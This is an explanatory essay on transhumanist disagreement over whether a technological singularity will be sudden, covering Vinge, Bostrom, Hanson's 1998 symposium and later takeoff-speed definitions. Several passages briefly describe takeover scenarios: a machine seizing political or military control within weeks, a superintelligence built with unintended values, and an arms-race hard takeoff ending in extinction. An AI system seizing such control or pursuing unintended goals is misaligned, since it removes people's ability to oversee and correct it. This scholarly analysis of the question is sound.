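# Will the technological singularity be sudden, and will it happen at all? The division among transhumanists

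## Bostrom's report of a divided movement

Transhumanism is a movement whose members believe that technology can and should fundamentally improve the human condition. They want to end ageing and increase people's intellectual, physical and psychological capacities, and they regard the present human species as an early stage of development. Many also expect machines to outthink people one day, but since the 1990s they have disagreed about what would happen then. Some foresee a technological singularity, a point at which technological change becomes so fast that it transforms the world within a very short time. Others think that progress in artificial intelligence (AI) will probably never cause such an abrupt change. The philosopher Nick Bostrom recorded this disagreement in one sentence of *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005).

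### The movement and its meeting places

Bostrom credits the biologist Julian Huxley with the word "transhumanism" and Max More with first defining it in its modern sense. More and Tom Morrow started *Extropy Magazine* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, using "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy. The institute held conferences, but Bostrom thinks its email list, the Extropians list, may have mattered more. Many people first encountered transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s. He says the quality of the postings varied a great deal, but the best were well ahead of anything in print. Much of the dispute about the singularity therefore survives in emails and web pages rather than journal articles.

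Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998. They wanted an umbrella organization for transhumanists of all political views, and they wanted to make the movement, which some critics had found cultish, more academically respectable. By 2005 the association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries. Bostrom wrote one of its founding documents, a long list of questions and answers, and more than fifty people commented on it in draft. He describes it as a consensus or near-consensus document. Version 2.1, Bostrom's *The Transhumanist FAQ* (2003), has entries on superintelligence and the singularity.

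Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a mind that far surpasses the best human minds in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. He distinguishes a weak form, which is a human intellect running faster, from a strong form, which is smarter in kind. He points out that speeding up a dog's brain will never produce a human intellect, and there may be kinds of thought that even a very fast human brain could not reach. Human-level AI would only have to do the full range of a capable human's intellectual work. The dispute over the singularity is largely about how long it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, and from superintelligence to a transformed world.

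### Ulam, Good and Vinge

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through *John von Neumann* (1958), a memorial essay by his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam mentions a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it was making in human life. The trend seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving regularly, for instance by growing without limit. Ulam gives no date for the turning point in human history and does not connect it with thinking machines, although he writes about von Neumann's work on computers elsewhere in the essay. Ulam is paraphrasing the conversation, so it is unclear which of the two men chose the word.

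The statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the discussion with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which Bostrom dates to 1965. It opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, which is close to what transhumanists later called superintelligence. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He considered it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, but no one did. In the famous passage, he writes that human intelligence would be left far behind, but not how quickly. Bostrom nevertheless credits him with the first clear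 statement of the singularity hypothesis, which requires a very short time span.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, applied Ulam's word "singularity" to the arrival of Good's machines. In *What is the Singularity?*, an essay better known as "The Coming Technological Singularity", Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The writer Charles Platt had remarked that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. So that his own deadline could not keep moving, Vinge added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He based the forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

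Vinge's idea was broader than Good's in that it included three routes to superhuman intelligence besides intelligent computers: large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. Vinge thought von Neumann had been considering normal technical progress, whereas he himself saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. He expected the change to come faster than any earlier technical revolution, and wrote that the old rules might disappear "in the blink of an eye".

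Vinge allowed that the singularity might never happen. Critics such as Roger Penrose and John Searle had argued against machine minds altogether, and a minority at a 1992 workshop suspected that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed. If that minority was right, he wrote, the hardware of the day might fall short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work needed for further improvement. People would have very powerful machines, but none would ever wake up, and people would probably look back on the period as a golden age. These are all reasons to doubt that superhuman machines will arrive. They don't support the view, important among transhumanists, that the machines will arrive but the world will still change gradually.

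### The two views

In his history, Bostrom discusses Ulam, Good and Vinge in the same order and distinguishes two predictions. The first is that technology will profoundly affect humanity in the coming decades if trends such as Moore's law continue (in his rough version of the law, computing power doubles every eighteen months to two years). The second, the singularity hypothesis, adds some kind of discontinuity. Its more specific modern form is the prediction that self-improving AI will at some point cause radical changes within a very short time.

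Bostrom writes that transhumanists hold diverging views about the singularity. Some "see it as a likely scenario", while others believe it "more probable that there will never be any very sudden and dramatic changes" as a result of progress in AI. He then moves on to a related mystical idea, which he traces from the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin to the physicist Frank Tipler. He reports that this idea has not caught on among transhumanists.

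Bostrom's sentence draws the division loosely. The doubters deny only that change will be both sudden and dramatic, so they could include someone who expects AI to remake the world over fifty years as well as someone who expects AI research to stall. The two descriptions can even fit the same person. Someone who gives the singularity a probability of 40 per cent could reasonably call it a likely scenario, as scenarios go, but would also have to say that it will more probably never happen. In a 1998 reply to his commentators, Vinge agreed with Bostrom that the singularity was just one possible scenario, and called it one of the more likely ones.

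Bostrom's FAQ entry, which is two years older than the history, is more definite about speed. He writes that some thinkers conjecture a time when the curve of technological progress becomes nearly vertical, and the world might change almost beyond recognition within months, days or even hours. The most likely cause would be a greater-than-human intelligence that rapidly enhances itself. He also warns about a claim that often accompanies this one, that nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity. Unpredictability and suddenness are separate questions, and each needs its own argument.

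Bostrom reports in the FAQ that transhumanists held very different opinions about how probable Vinge's scenario was. The believers in a singularity nearly all expected it in this century, and many thought it likely within several decades. Transhumanists therefore disagreed much more about whether it would come than about when.

The same document shows that superintelligence itself was much less controversial. The FAQ's current version, on Humanity+'s website *What is Transhumanism?* (Humanity+ is the association's present name), says that the vast majority of transhumanists expect both superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology, the construction of objects atom by atom, in less than a hundred years. Since transhumanists disagreed widely about Vinge's scenario, it seems that many of them expected minds far beyond the human without expecting a singularity, though the quantities are too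 vague to tell how many.

People could also belong to the movement while expecting only steady progress and no singularity. Bostrom writes in the history that transhumanism does not depend on superintelligence or any other technology that revolutionary. Genetic screening of embryos, drugs for memory and mood, anti-ageing medicine and closer links between people and computers were either available in 2005 or a few decades off, and he thought that together they could profoundly transform the human condition.

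Bostrom was about as well placed as anyone to know what transhumanists thought, having co-founded the association, written its FAQ and taken part in the debate on the singularity. He also took part in the wider argument about AI. In the history, he lists himself with Marvin Minsky, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil among those who had given reasons to take seriously the possibility of human-level AI in the first half of this century. When he reprinted the history in 2011, he left the sentence on the division unchanged, including the word "today", so it is best read as a description of the movement in 2005.

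Bostrom names nobody on either side and does not say how many people held each view. He quotes Good and Vinge for the idea of an explosion but gives no argument for expecting gradual change. The FAQ is not an independent check, because Bostrom wrote it too, and its entry on the singularity cites only Ulam, Good and Vinge. However, according to Humanity+, close to a hundred people contributed to the FAQ over the years. If transhumanists had broadly agreed about the singularity, some of these contributors would presumably have objected to the statement that they differed widely. It is therefore fairly safe to accept that a division existed, but the participants' own writings are needed to establish who held which view and why.

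### The 1998 symposium

The fullest record of the dispute is a symposium that the economist Robin Hanson organised seven years before Bostrom's history appeared. In his introduction to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), Hanson complained that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that people rarely stayed with one topic long enough to examine it. He therefore invited 34 people to comment on the writings of a single author, Vinge. *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (1998) gives the limit as 1,500 words each. Thirteen people commented, and Vinge answered all of them by name.

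The thirteen were Gregory Benford, Nick Bostrom, David Brin, Damien Broderick, Alexander Chislenko, Hanson himself, Peter McCluskey, Max More, Michael Nielsen, Mitchell Porter, Anders Sandberg, Damien Sullivan and Eliezer Yudkowsky. I. J. Good was invited but did not comment. Neither did Minsky, Moravec, the physicist Freeman Dyson or the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler. The collection is therefore not a cross-section of informed opinion in 1998. It is close to the centre of the transhumanist movement, and Humanity+ also credits at least nine of the thirteen with a part in the FAQ. But it is not purely transhumanist, since Hanson also invited science-fiction writers such as Benford and Brin.

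Two weeks of open discussion followed on the Extropians list, starting on 6 September. In *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19* (1998), Hanson had passed on Vinge's warning that university duties might make his replies slow or brief. A selection of fifteen messages by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) is still online. *The Transhumanist Reader* later reprinted part of the symposium as *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, by eight authors (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013).

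It was hard to hold the participants to one question. On 11 September Hanson wrote that lots of people saw big, fast change coming, but that few seemed to agree on what it was or why they expected it. Five days later Vinge distinguished three possibilities: no singularity, or none that anyone would recognise; a hard takeoff, in which the transition to superintelligence takes hours to months; and a soft takeoff, in which it takes years or decades. In the same message he reduced his own concept of the singularity to two points, that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress and that progress after that would be qualitatively harder to understand than past advances.

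Hanson noticed that neither point concerns speed, and he answered within the hour that he had been mistaken to think Vinge's concept specific enough to focus a debate. He wrote that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon superhuman intelligence would come and how fast things would then move, but that these opinions were not part of the concept and Vinge was not willing to defend them. This was a little harsh, because Vinge had briefly given a reason for expecting great speed in his reply to Bostrom. He called a nearly vertical curve of progress "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence, and argued for it mostly by analogy with the past.

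## What counts as a sudden singularity

Vinge was answering Bostrom, who had complained in his contribution to the symposium that authors meant different things by "the singularity", and that some changed their meaning from one occasion to the next. Bostrom separated three claims. *Verticality* is the claim that technological progress will at some point become so fast that its curve is nearly vertical. *Superintelligence* is the claim that someone will create minds far beyond the best human ones. *Unpredictability* is the claim that people today can foresee nothing beyond a certain point, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

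Bostrom had the impression that Vinge believed all three claims, but could not tell whether all three were part of the definition. If superintelligent machines arrived and progress became nearly vertical, but people had foreseen the results fairly well, one could say either that there was no singularity or that there was one and Vinge had misdescribed it. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people would not talk past one another.

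Any of the claims could be true while the other two are false. Imagine small general-purpose factories that copy themselves every week and work from designs that human engineers have already finished. Production would climb almost vertically, yet no mind would be smarter than before, and anyone could look up in the catalogue what was coming. (Bostrom doubted that nanotechnology would work like this. Without superintelligence, he thought, the design problems would be huge and it would take several years for nanotechnology to produce most things, which is very fast by today's standards but not a singularity.)

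Superintelligence could occur alone. A machine might far surpass the best human scientists but cost as much to run as a particle accelerator. If it did what its owners asked and had to wait for clinical trials and building crews, the world might improve steadily for sixty years, along lines the owners had announced in advance. Alexander Chislenko, another of the commentators, thought that most people had already reached Unpredictability in 1998, because they had no useful model of how their civilisation was changing. He expected the future to remain about equally confusing to them.

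Whether machines will one day outthink people is a separate question from whether the world will change in a week, so evidence that the world changes slowly does not show that superintelligence is impossible.

### Whether anyone can see past the singularity

steven0461 (2012), in *Event Horizon Thesis*, a wiki page on the discussion site LessWrong, gives a short argument for Unpredictability. If you could always predict what a superintelligence would do, you would be a superintelligence yourself. This is right as far as it goes, but it depends on the word "always". A beginner at chess cannot predict a grandmaster's next move, and can still predict who will win.

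Bostrom wanted to drop Unpredictability from the definition because he thought it created a mental block. He pointed out that it is a much stronger claim than saying people know little now about the world after the singularity, because it means they cannot know anything about it. Anyone who believed this would also have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since nobody could predict the effects of any present action.

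Bostrom also predicted that a superintelligence would probably start to colonise space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, economic theory would predict part of their behaviour. Above all, he argued, people would create the first superintelligences, or become them, and so could influence what these minds valued. Someone who knew those values could say roughly what state the world would settle into. He allowed that the builders might make a serious mistake and produce a machine with values they never intended, and that people might know the values and still be unable to work out what the resulting world would look like, or to imagine living in it.

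A critic could reject the assumptions behind these predictions, and the prediction about values looks especially fragile because it requires the builders to succeed. But a single reasonable forecast is enough to refute the claim that nothing can be foreseen.

Other participants criticized Vinge's comparisons between people and lower animals. Hal Finney, a programmer who often wrote on the Extropians list, observed that a butterfly's crude model of its surroundings works quite well for humans. The butterfly treats them as large animals and avoids them, which is often right. People might likewise get the simple things right about superhuman minds without understanding their thoughts. Hanson argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Humans can think abstractly and already have several sciences of the mind, so he expected the future to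 become gradually harder to foresee the further ahead people looked, as it usually does, with no abrupt cutoff.

Vinge said he had no decisive answer to this, although his intuition still favoured the stronger claim. Hanson had little objection to Vinge's milder claim, that progress would become harder to understand, and wrote that the central issue was now timing. He said most thoughtful people would grant that superhuman AI and a hardly imaginable world might come about over a billion years. Vinge expected superhuman AI within a few decades and such a world within a few years after that.

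### How Sandberg and More sorted the meanings

By 1998 the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg had distinguished three ideas of the singularity, which Damien Broderick reported in the symposium. In the *Transcension*, people augment themselves or upload their minds into computers, and become something completely different and unknowable. The *Inflexion Point* is where the S-shaped curve of progress begins to level off. The *Wall*, or prediction horizon, is the date after which things get too strange to predict. Sandberg considered the Transcension the most dangerous of the three because it is so overwhelming. Many discussions ended with the remark that nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, much as a believer might end one by invoking the will of God.

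The Wall is the same idea as Bostrom's Unpredictability. The Transcension is mainly about what people become, and it could take hours or centuries. The Inflexion Point puts the singularity at the moment when acceleration ends, and few other writers used the word that way.

More and Kurzweil (2002) compared their views in an online conversation, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, for which More also distinguished three senses of the term. His prediction horizon again corresponds to the Wall, but he noticed two versions of it. Some people expect to hit the horizon on a particular date, often around 2035. Others think it recedes as people advance, like an ordinary horizon, even if the number of years anyone can see ahead keeps shrinking. More's AI-singularity, which he associated with the roboticist Hans Moravec, combines Superintelligence with Verticality: superintelligent machines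 follow immediately after human-level AI and leave humans behind in a runaway acceleration. In the surge, the sense More himself accepted, technology transforms the human condition "rapidly but not discontinuously". People could be at different stages at the same time. For example, they might stop ageing before anyone became superintelligent.

More's surge matters to the dispute among transhumanists because it has nearly everything people associate with the singularity except the abrupt break. It ends in superintelligence and a posthuman way of life that people today probably could not comprehend. More called it a singularity because it would be brief by historical standards.

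By the end of the next decade the list had grown. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings, including a crisis brought on by growing complexity and the arrival of a new level of social organisation. Building on an observation he credited to Bostrom's 1998 comment, he sorted the main ones into three groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. "Accelerating change" is a much weaker idea than Verticality, since Sandberg includes ordinary exponential growth in it. He added that a singularity might be local, affecting one machine or a small group, or global, affecting the whole economy. Bostrom eventually gave up on the word, explaining in *Superintelligence* (2014) that he was not writing about the "miscellaneous notions" that people gather under it.

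One of Sandberg's nine meanings is infinite progress in a finite time, which he found few people, if any, thought plausible. Critics have nevertheless dismissed the whole idea of a singularity, arguing that nothing physical can become infinite. Vinge repeatedly said he did not mean infinite progress, and in notes for a conference talk he pointed out that even a mathematical singularity need not involve anything infinite (Vinge 2005). Peter McCluskey had complained in the symposium that the word's mathematical sound encouraged apocalyptically minded people to imagine progress as a sheer step instead of an S-curve, and Vinge agreed that this was probably the word's greatest weakness.

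### Three measures of suddenness

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022), a philosopher and critic of the hypothesis, takes a more exact formulation from Ammon Eden and colleagues. A singularity hypothesis, in this formulation, is the claim that growth in a specified quantity will accelerate and that this acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Thorstad's quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving machines. He also requires the growth to last, since a short burst would produce much more modest gains. He notes that most advocates have in mind machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Using computing power or world output as the quantity would give a different hypothesis.

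"Accelerating" is ambiguous because growth can be measured in absolute or relative terms. A rise from 1 to 2 equals a rise from 2 to 3 in absolute terms, but a rise from 2 to 4 in relative terms, which economists normally use. A quantity that grows by 2 per cent a year accelerates in absolute terms, because 2 per cent of a larger amount is more, but its relative growth stays constant. Thorstad calculates that such a quantity would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. A quantity that doubles every two years would take twenty.

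Thorstad uses "discontinuity" to mean a fundamental change in humanity's situation, after which its fate depends largely on machines. Such a change need not be sudden. If machines took control of the world over sixty years, historians might well call that a discontinuity, even though no single year had differed much from the one before. Suddenness has to be measured separately, and there are at least three ways to measure it, which often give different results.

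*Calendar time* is the length of the interval between two events, so anyone who uses it has to name both. In his 2005 notes, Vinge describes a hard takeoff as one that lasts "perhaps less than 100 hours" and has no obvious precursors. After a soft takeoff, people might still argue about when it began and ended. Other authors use different cutoffs. According to Thorstad, Bostrom's 2014 book calls a takeoff "fast" only if it takes minutes, hours or days, and "moderate" if it takes months or years.

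The choice of interval can affect how sceptical people appear. Thorstad cites a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Their median estimate was a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence would arrive within two years of human-level AI. Yet more than half gave a probability above 40 per cent to a weaker version of the argument for an intelligence explosion.

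*Growth rate* is how fast the chosen quantity is increasing at a given moment, and doubling time is a convenient way to express it. *Departure from the earlier trend* is the gap between what happens and a prediction made by extending the old curve. If a machine's ability rises in one day by as much as it had risen in the previous ten years, the departure is about ten years of progress. Vinge's phrase about precursors concerns this measure, so his definition of a hard takeoff combines short duration with lack of warning. Either could occur without the other, since a transition might last four days but follow a decade of unmistakable warnings.

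In his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year means 100 per cent. Both are far above the world economy's recent growth of about 3 per cent a year. The takeoff is slow if growth climbs to 19 per cent and stays there for four years before reaching 100 per cent, but fast if it jumps from 5 per cent to 100 per cent. Christiano expected a slow takeoff, and emphasised that this meant AI would have large effects earlier, because the economy would already be changing dramatically before anyone built a superintelligence.

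Christiano's definition counts some very fast growth as a slow takeoff. Suppose that world output doubles in four years, then in two, then in one, growing eightfold in seven years. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the one before, output would reach infinity at the end of the eighth year. Growth whose equation becomes infinite at a definite date is called a finite-time singularity. It would still be a slow takeoff here because the definition tests for a departure from trend, by checking whether a milder acceleration comes first, and doesn't limit how fast output may grow afterwards. The definition also covers only output, but a machine might seize political or military control in a few weeks, before any change appeared in economic figures.

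### Some cases

The Industrial Revolution is the usual historical comparison. Hanson fitted a curve to estimates of world output over the past two million years and found that it consisted of a few growth modes, long eras in each of which the economy doubled at a roughly steady rate. Sandberg gives the doubling times as 909 years for the farming era and 6.3 years for the industrial one. (The second number comes from the fitted curve; the real world economy has never doubled so quickly.)

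On these numbers the growth rate rose more than a hundredfold. If the farming-era trend had continued, the economy would have grown by about 16 per cent between 1700 and 1900, but it grew several times over. The change still took generations. It was also gradual in Christiano's sense, if one scales up his periods, because world output doubled over several decades before it first doubled within two decades. Hanson finds that the economy changes modes in less than one doubling time of the older mode, which for the Industrial Revolution means only that the change took less than nine centuries.

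A breakthrough may also stay in the laboratory for a while. Suppose a company's AI goes from human level to far beyond it over a weekend, but hospitals, factories and governments take ten years to make use of it. World output quadruples in that decade, doubling every five years. The AI has had a hard takeoff on any definition, but the world has not. Christiano's comparison does not apply, because output never doubles within a year. In Sandberg's terms, the singularity is local and fast, while the global change is slow.

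More gave Kurzweil a milder example. Businesses had used computers for decades before the effect on productivity became evident in the mid-1990s, when companies finally reorganised their work around them. People who disagree about whether AI will bring a sudden singularity may therefore agree about what the AI will be able to do and disagree only about how long its effects will take to appear.

Change can also look abrupt when the trend has not altered. Suppose that the ability of AI systems doubles every year for thirty years, and that a journalist first takes an interest in the twenty-fifth. Over the next five years she sees a 32-fold improvement that seems to have come from nowhere, although the growth rate has been constant throughout. In his reply to More, Kurzweil made the related point that exponential growth never becomes infinite but may appear so to someone who cannot follow it.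 He also said that such growth becomes explosive after the "knee of the curve", which is misleading because an exponential curve has no knee. On any chart that starts at zero and stops at the present, the latest doubling fills the top half, whatever the date.

Linear growth can also produce this effect. Sandberg formalises an idea of Eliezer Yudkowsky's, in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises in a straight line, *Y*(*t*) = *a* + *bt*. People are bad at telling apart levels of intelligence far below their own, so Sandberg lets the machine's *apparent* intelligence grow as *e*^(*a* + *bt*). If machines gained one point a year, and the whole human range ran from 100 to 105, observers would see a century of stupid machines and then five years in which the machines overtook everybody. Sandberg adds that a machine's power to affect the world might follow the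 same steep curve. In that case there would be a real jump in power, though not in intelligence, which is a good reason to insist, as Thorstad does, that people say which quantity they mean.

### A singularity without suddenness

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has used "singularity" for a continuous transition. He opens his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) by saying that humanity is past the event horizon and that the takeoff has started. An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, and no light from inside it can reach an outside observer. Writers on the singularity often use it as an image for a future that cannot be predicted. But Altman goes on to forecast what AI will do in 2026 and 2027, so he evidently thinks prediction is still possible.

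He expects superintelligence and enormous gains in science and productivity, but he thinks they will come bit by bit. A new ability amazes people, then they get used to it and soon demand more. He sees progress as one smooth exponential curve, which always looks vertical when people look forward and flat when they look back.

Altman's singularity takes years or decades and follows a smooth curve, with no departure from trend. Growth along that curve could still be very fast. He raises the possibility that researchers with AI could do a decade's work in a year, or even in a month, which would be a 120-fold acceleration. If the results left the laboratory at anything like that speed, it is hard to see how people would get used to them. Altman also runs a company that benefits if the public expects a comfortable transition, so his optimism is weak evidence that one is coming. His singularity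 is close to More's surge and lacks the very short time span that Bostrom included in the singularity hypothesis.

### The possible futures

The dispute that Bostrom reported can be reduced to three possibilities. The table classifies them by how fast the world changes, so the breakthrough that takes ten years to spread belongs in the middle row, no matter how quickly the machine improved.

| Future | Example | Sudden and dramatic change from AI? |
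|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence | AI research stalls at or below human level, while medicine and other technologies continue to advance | No |
| Superintelligence with gradual change | Machines far surpass people, and the world is transformed over several decades | No: dramatic, but not sudden |
| Superintelligence with abrupt change | Machines far surpass people and remake the world within days or months | Yes |

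Bostrom's first group thinks the bottom row is likely, while his second group could accept either of the other rows. Someone might expect superintelligent machines to raise economic growth to 10 per cent a year and hold it there for fifty years. World output would then double about every seven years and end up 117 times as large, compared with a little over four times at 3 per cent. This person would fit into the second group despite expecting an enormous change, because no single year would bring a break.

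The boundary between gradual and abrupt change is also vague. A historian would consider a transition of ten or fifteen years very sudden, while someone waiting for it would find it rather slow, so a person who expected such a transition could reasonably claim to belong to either group.

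## What individual transhumanists have expected

Bostrom did not say who belonged to his two groups, but ten people in the debate wrote enough between 1998 and 2005 to show roughly where they stood. Nine took part in the 1998 symposium. The tenth, Kurzweil, soon became the best-known prophet of the singularity but was not among the 34 invitees Hanson listed.

An asterisk in the table marks people who did not clearly belong to the transhumanist movement. Vinge had given transhumanists the idea of the singularity, Broderick was a science-fiction writer and critic who reported on them sympathetically, and Nielsen was a physicist.

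| Person | Did he expect superintelligence? | Did he expect abrupt change? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Yes, with near certainty | Yes; the last stage might take a fraction of a second | 2005 to 2030, with 2005 as a target |
| Vernor Vinge* | Yes, as the likeliest outcome | Yes, as the likeliest outcome | 2005 to 2030 |
| Damien Broderick* | Probably | Probably, after decades of build-up | Around 2050, perhaps as early as 2020 |
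| Nick Bostrom | Yes | Thought it possible, without giving a probability | Human-level AI possibly before 2050 |
| Ray Kurzweil | Yes | Explosive change, but along a smooth curve | Human-level AI in 2029, singularity in 2045 |
| Max More | Yes | No; a surge that is brief only by historical standards | 2020 to 2100, probably around 2050 |
| Robin Hanson | Expected faster and modified human minds, running on computers | No, apart from spurts of economic growth | Beginning within a century |
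| Alexander Chislenko | Expected ever smarter people and machines | No | None |
| Anders Sandberg | Discussed it without a forecast | Gave no forecast, but expected acceleration for at least a few decades | None |
| Michael Nielsen* | Assumed it for the sake of argument | Took no position on speed | "The next few decades", also assumed |

Nobody in the table thought that AI would most probably stall for good. In this small group, the people who rejected abrupt change did not think superintelligence impossible. They still expected minds that would differ greatly from present human ones and outdo them in at least some ways.

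### Positions between the extremes

In 1998 More had no doubt that human-level AI would come at some point, but he doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow. He thought that step might take years, decades or even centuries. He found it curious that Vinge's audiences had usually objected to the idea of human-level AI instead. Vinge confirmed that most people he had met found human-level machines harder to believe in than the jump that would follow.

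Even if superintelligence appeared suddenly, More expected its effects on the world to be continuous, because the superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. He acknowledged that he might be wrong.

In 1998, More concluded, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity." Four years later, when he and Kurzweil compared their views, More said that he did see a singularity in the future, and explained that he meant the surge. His forecast had hardly changed, but he would have changed camps if transhumanists were sorted by whether they said they believed in the singularity. He did become more definite about dates, placing the transition no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100. He hoped he was being too pessimistic, since his best guess would put him in his eighties or nineties. He also granted that a single runaway AI was entirely possible, but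 thought superintelligence was more likely to come from networks of people and computers or from closer links between the two.

Kurzweil is hard to place in this division. He told More that his laws of technological evolution implied "at least a 'surge' form of Singularity" in the first half of the century, and he called it conservative to expect that researchers would understand the human brain well enough by 2029 to recreate its powers. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel pointed out that Kurzweil's dates leave sixteen years between human-level AI and the singularity, which Goertzel thought much too long (Goertzel (2015), *Superintelligence*). The gap is also far longer than Vinge's hours or months. If Bostrom's "very short time" means less than a few years, Kurzweil does not belong with the transhumanists who expected a singularity in that sense, even though he is the most famous believer in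 one.

The larger disagreement between Kurzweil and More was about whether anything could stop the process. More could imagine biological warfare ending the human race, or a culture rebelling against change in the name of stability. Kurzweil thought halting technological progress was essentially impossible. He argued that two world wars had not affected the underlying trends and that the Great Depression had been only a slight deviation from them.

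Hanson accepted in 1998 that the coming century would probably bring a wider variety of minds, including people who had uploaded themselves into computers, sped up and begun to modify themselves. He expected spurts of growth as these people made the easiest improvements, but saw no reason to think that growth would then accelerate faster than it had in the past.

Chislenko had once been closer to the first group. He wrote that he "no longer" believed in a single point at which development would speed up infinitely or break off from everything before it. The factors he watched had changed several times in 25 years. People had been excited about population growth until it slowed, then about energy use, then expansion into space, and by 1998 computer memory and speed. He remembered working out with his son how soon the boy would be as big as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five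 years. Chislenko still expected periods of increasingly fast growth that unaugmented people could not follow.

Sandberg thought technological growth would probably keep accelerating for at least a few decades, but that nobody could tell whether it would do so indefinitely, since something might change the nature of the process. He noticed that discussions of the singularity tended to assume such a change would come soon, but he saw no sign of one. Nielsen mainly questioned whether superintelligent machines would take over the areas of life in which people care about being dominant, remarking that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for President.

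Bostrom himself leaned towards the first group. He suspected that once computers were powerful enough, the software for superintelligence might follow within a few years, but said nobody could be sure. If the software proved very hard to write and nobody could upload a brain either, the singularity would be delayed. If superintelligence did arrive, he thought important features of the world could change radically in a very short time, even without nanotechnology.

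Some contributors not in the table held views that fit neither group well. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford expected that most of humanity would take no part in a singularity and would barely notice one. A few people might advance out of everyone else's sight, but they would still depend on the rest for their physical needs and have to protect themselves from envy. Vinge replied that such beings would probably soon have their own infrastructure. Damien Sullivan did not deny that minds thinking a thousand times faster than ours might "arise and swamp us all", but he considered this neither inevitable nor entirely likely.

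### Vinge's bet

During the open discussion, Vinge ranked the possible outcomes by likelihood, which hardly anyone else did, although he called it really foolish to bet at that point. His ranking as of the morning of 15 September appears in *Singularity* (Vinge, 1998), a message that Hanson forwarded to the Extropians list.

Vinge ranked a very hard takeoff first, "with fine-grained distribution", apparently meaning that superhuman intelligence would arise among a great many small connected processors rather than in one big machine. He ranked no singularity at all second, because people might never get beyond conventional software engineering and would fail to manage complexity. Two gentler routes tied for third. One was intelligence amplification, the use of computers to make people smarter, which he thought might develop slowly and then become explosive. The other was "Metaman", in which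 humanity and its machines gradually grow into a single global organism. Vinge expected a very gentle takeoff in that case, and recalled that an audience member at a 1982 AI conference had claimed it had already happened centuries ago.

Vinge ranked a hard takeoff first among at least five scenarios but gave no percentages, so he may have put its probability well below one half. If he gave it one chance in three, for example, he would have considered it the most likely single scenario and still thought it would probably not happen. Vinge, who originated the singularity concept, was therefore considerably less committed to a sudden singularity than many of his readers, and he considered total failure the main alternative, ahead of a gentle transition.

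In his answer to More, Vinge described what that failure might look like. He imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why it had been obvious that machines would never reach human level. The analyst would cite "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", according to which the greatest possible effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Every tenfold improvement in hardware would add the same fixed amount to what software could do, so exponential progress in hardware would allow only linear progress in software. Vinge did not claim that the law was true, and he called his own statement of it a bungle because he had not said how to measure the effectiveness of software.

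Vinge suggested how people could tell which outcome was more likely. If engineers kept building very large systems by deterministic methods, in which a designer specifies each step, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to non-deterministic, biological methods, the singularity was probably on its way, and within ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems as they describe animals. He mentioned two other symptoms, lasting unemployment caused by technology and research groups that no longer ran short of scientists and engineers. Modern neural networks, which engineers train on examples instead of programming line by line, are much closer to the biological methods than to the deterministic ones. By Vinge's test, this counts against Murphy's Counterpoint. But he presented the test as speculation, and it does not help distinguish a hard takeoff from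 a soft one.

In the same reply, Vinge said that he expected the transition to be "superfast" but hoped for a slow one, which would be "ever so much safer". He was most afraid of a hard takeoff during an arms race. He thought that two states with secret programmes, each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence would win for ever, might take enormous risks in the final hours, and that this could end in extinction.

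### Yudkowsky's certainty

Yudkowsky, a teenager at the time, wrote the most confident contribution to the symposium. He called his claims about the singularity "facts", though he explained in brackets that English has no word for an informed guess. The first was that it "happens to everyone and it will happen to us". He thought that every intelligent species goes through a singularity unless it destroys itself first, except for the one in a thousand built to delay it for a long time. He thought that humans were not one of these exceptions and said that they could not avoid the singularity.

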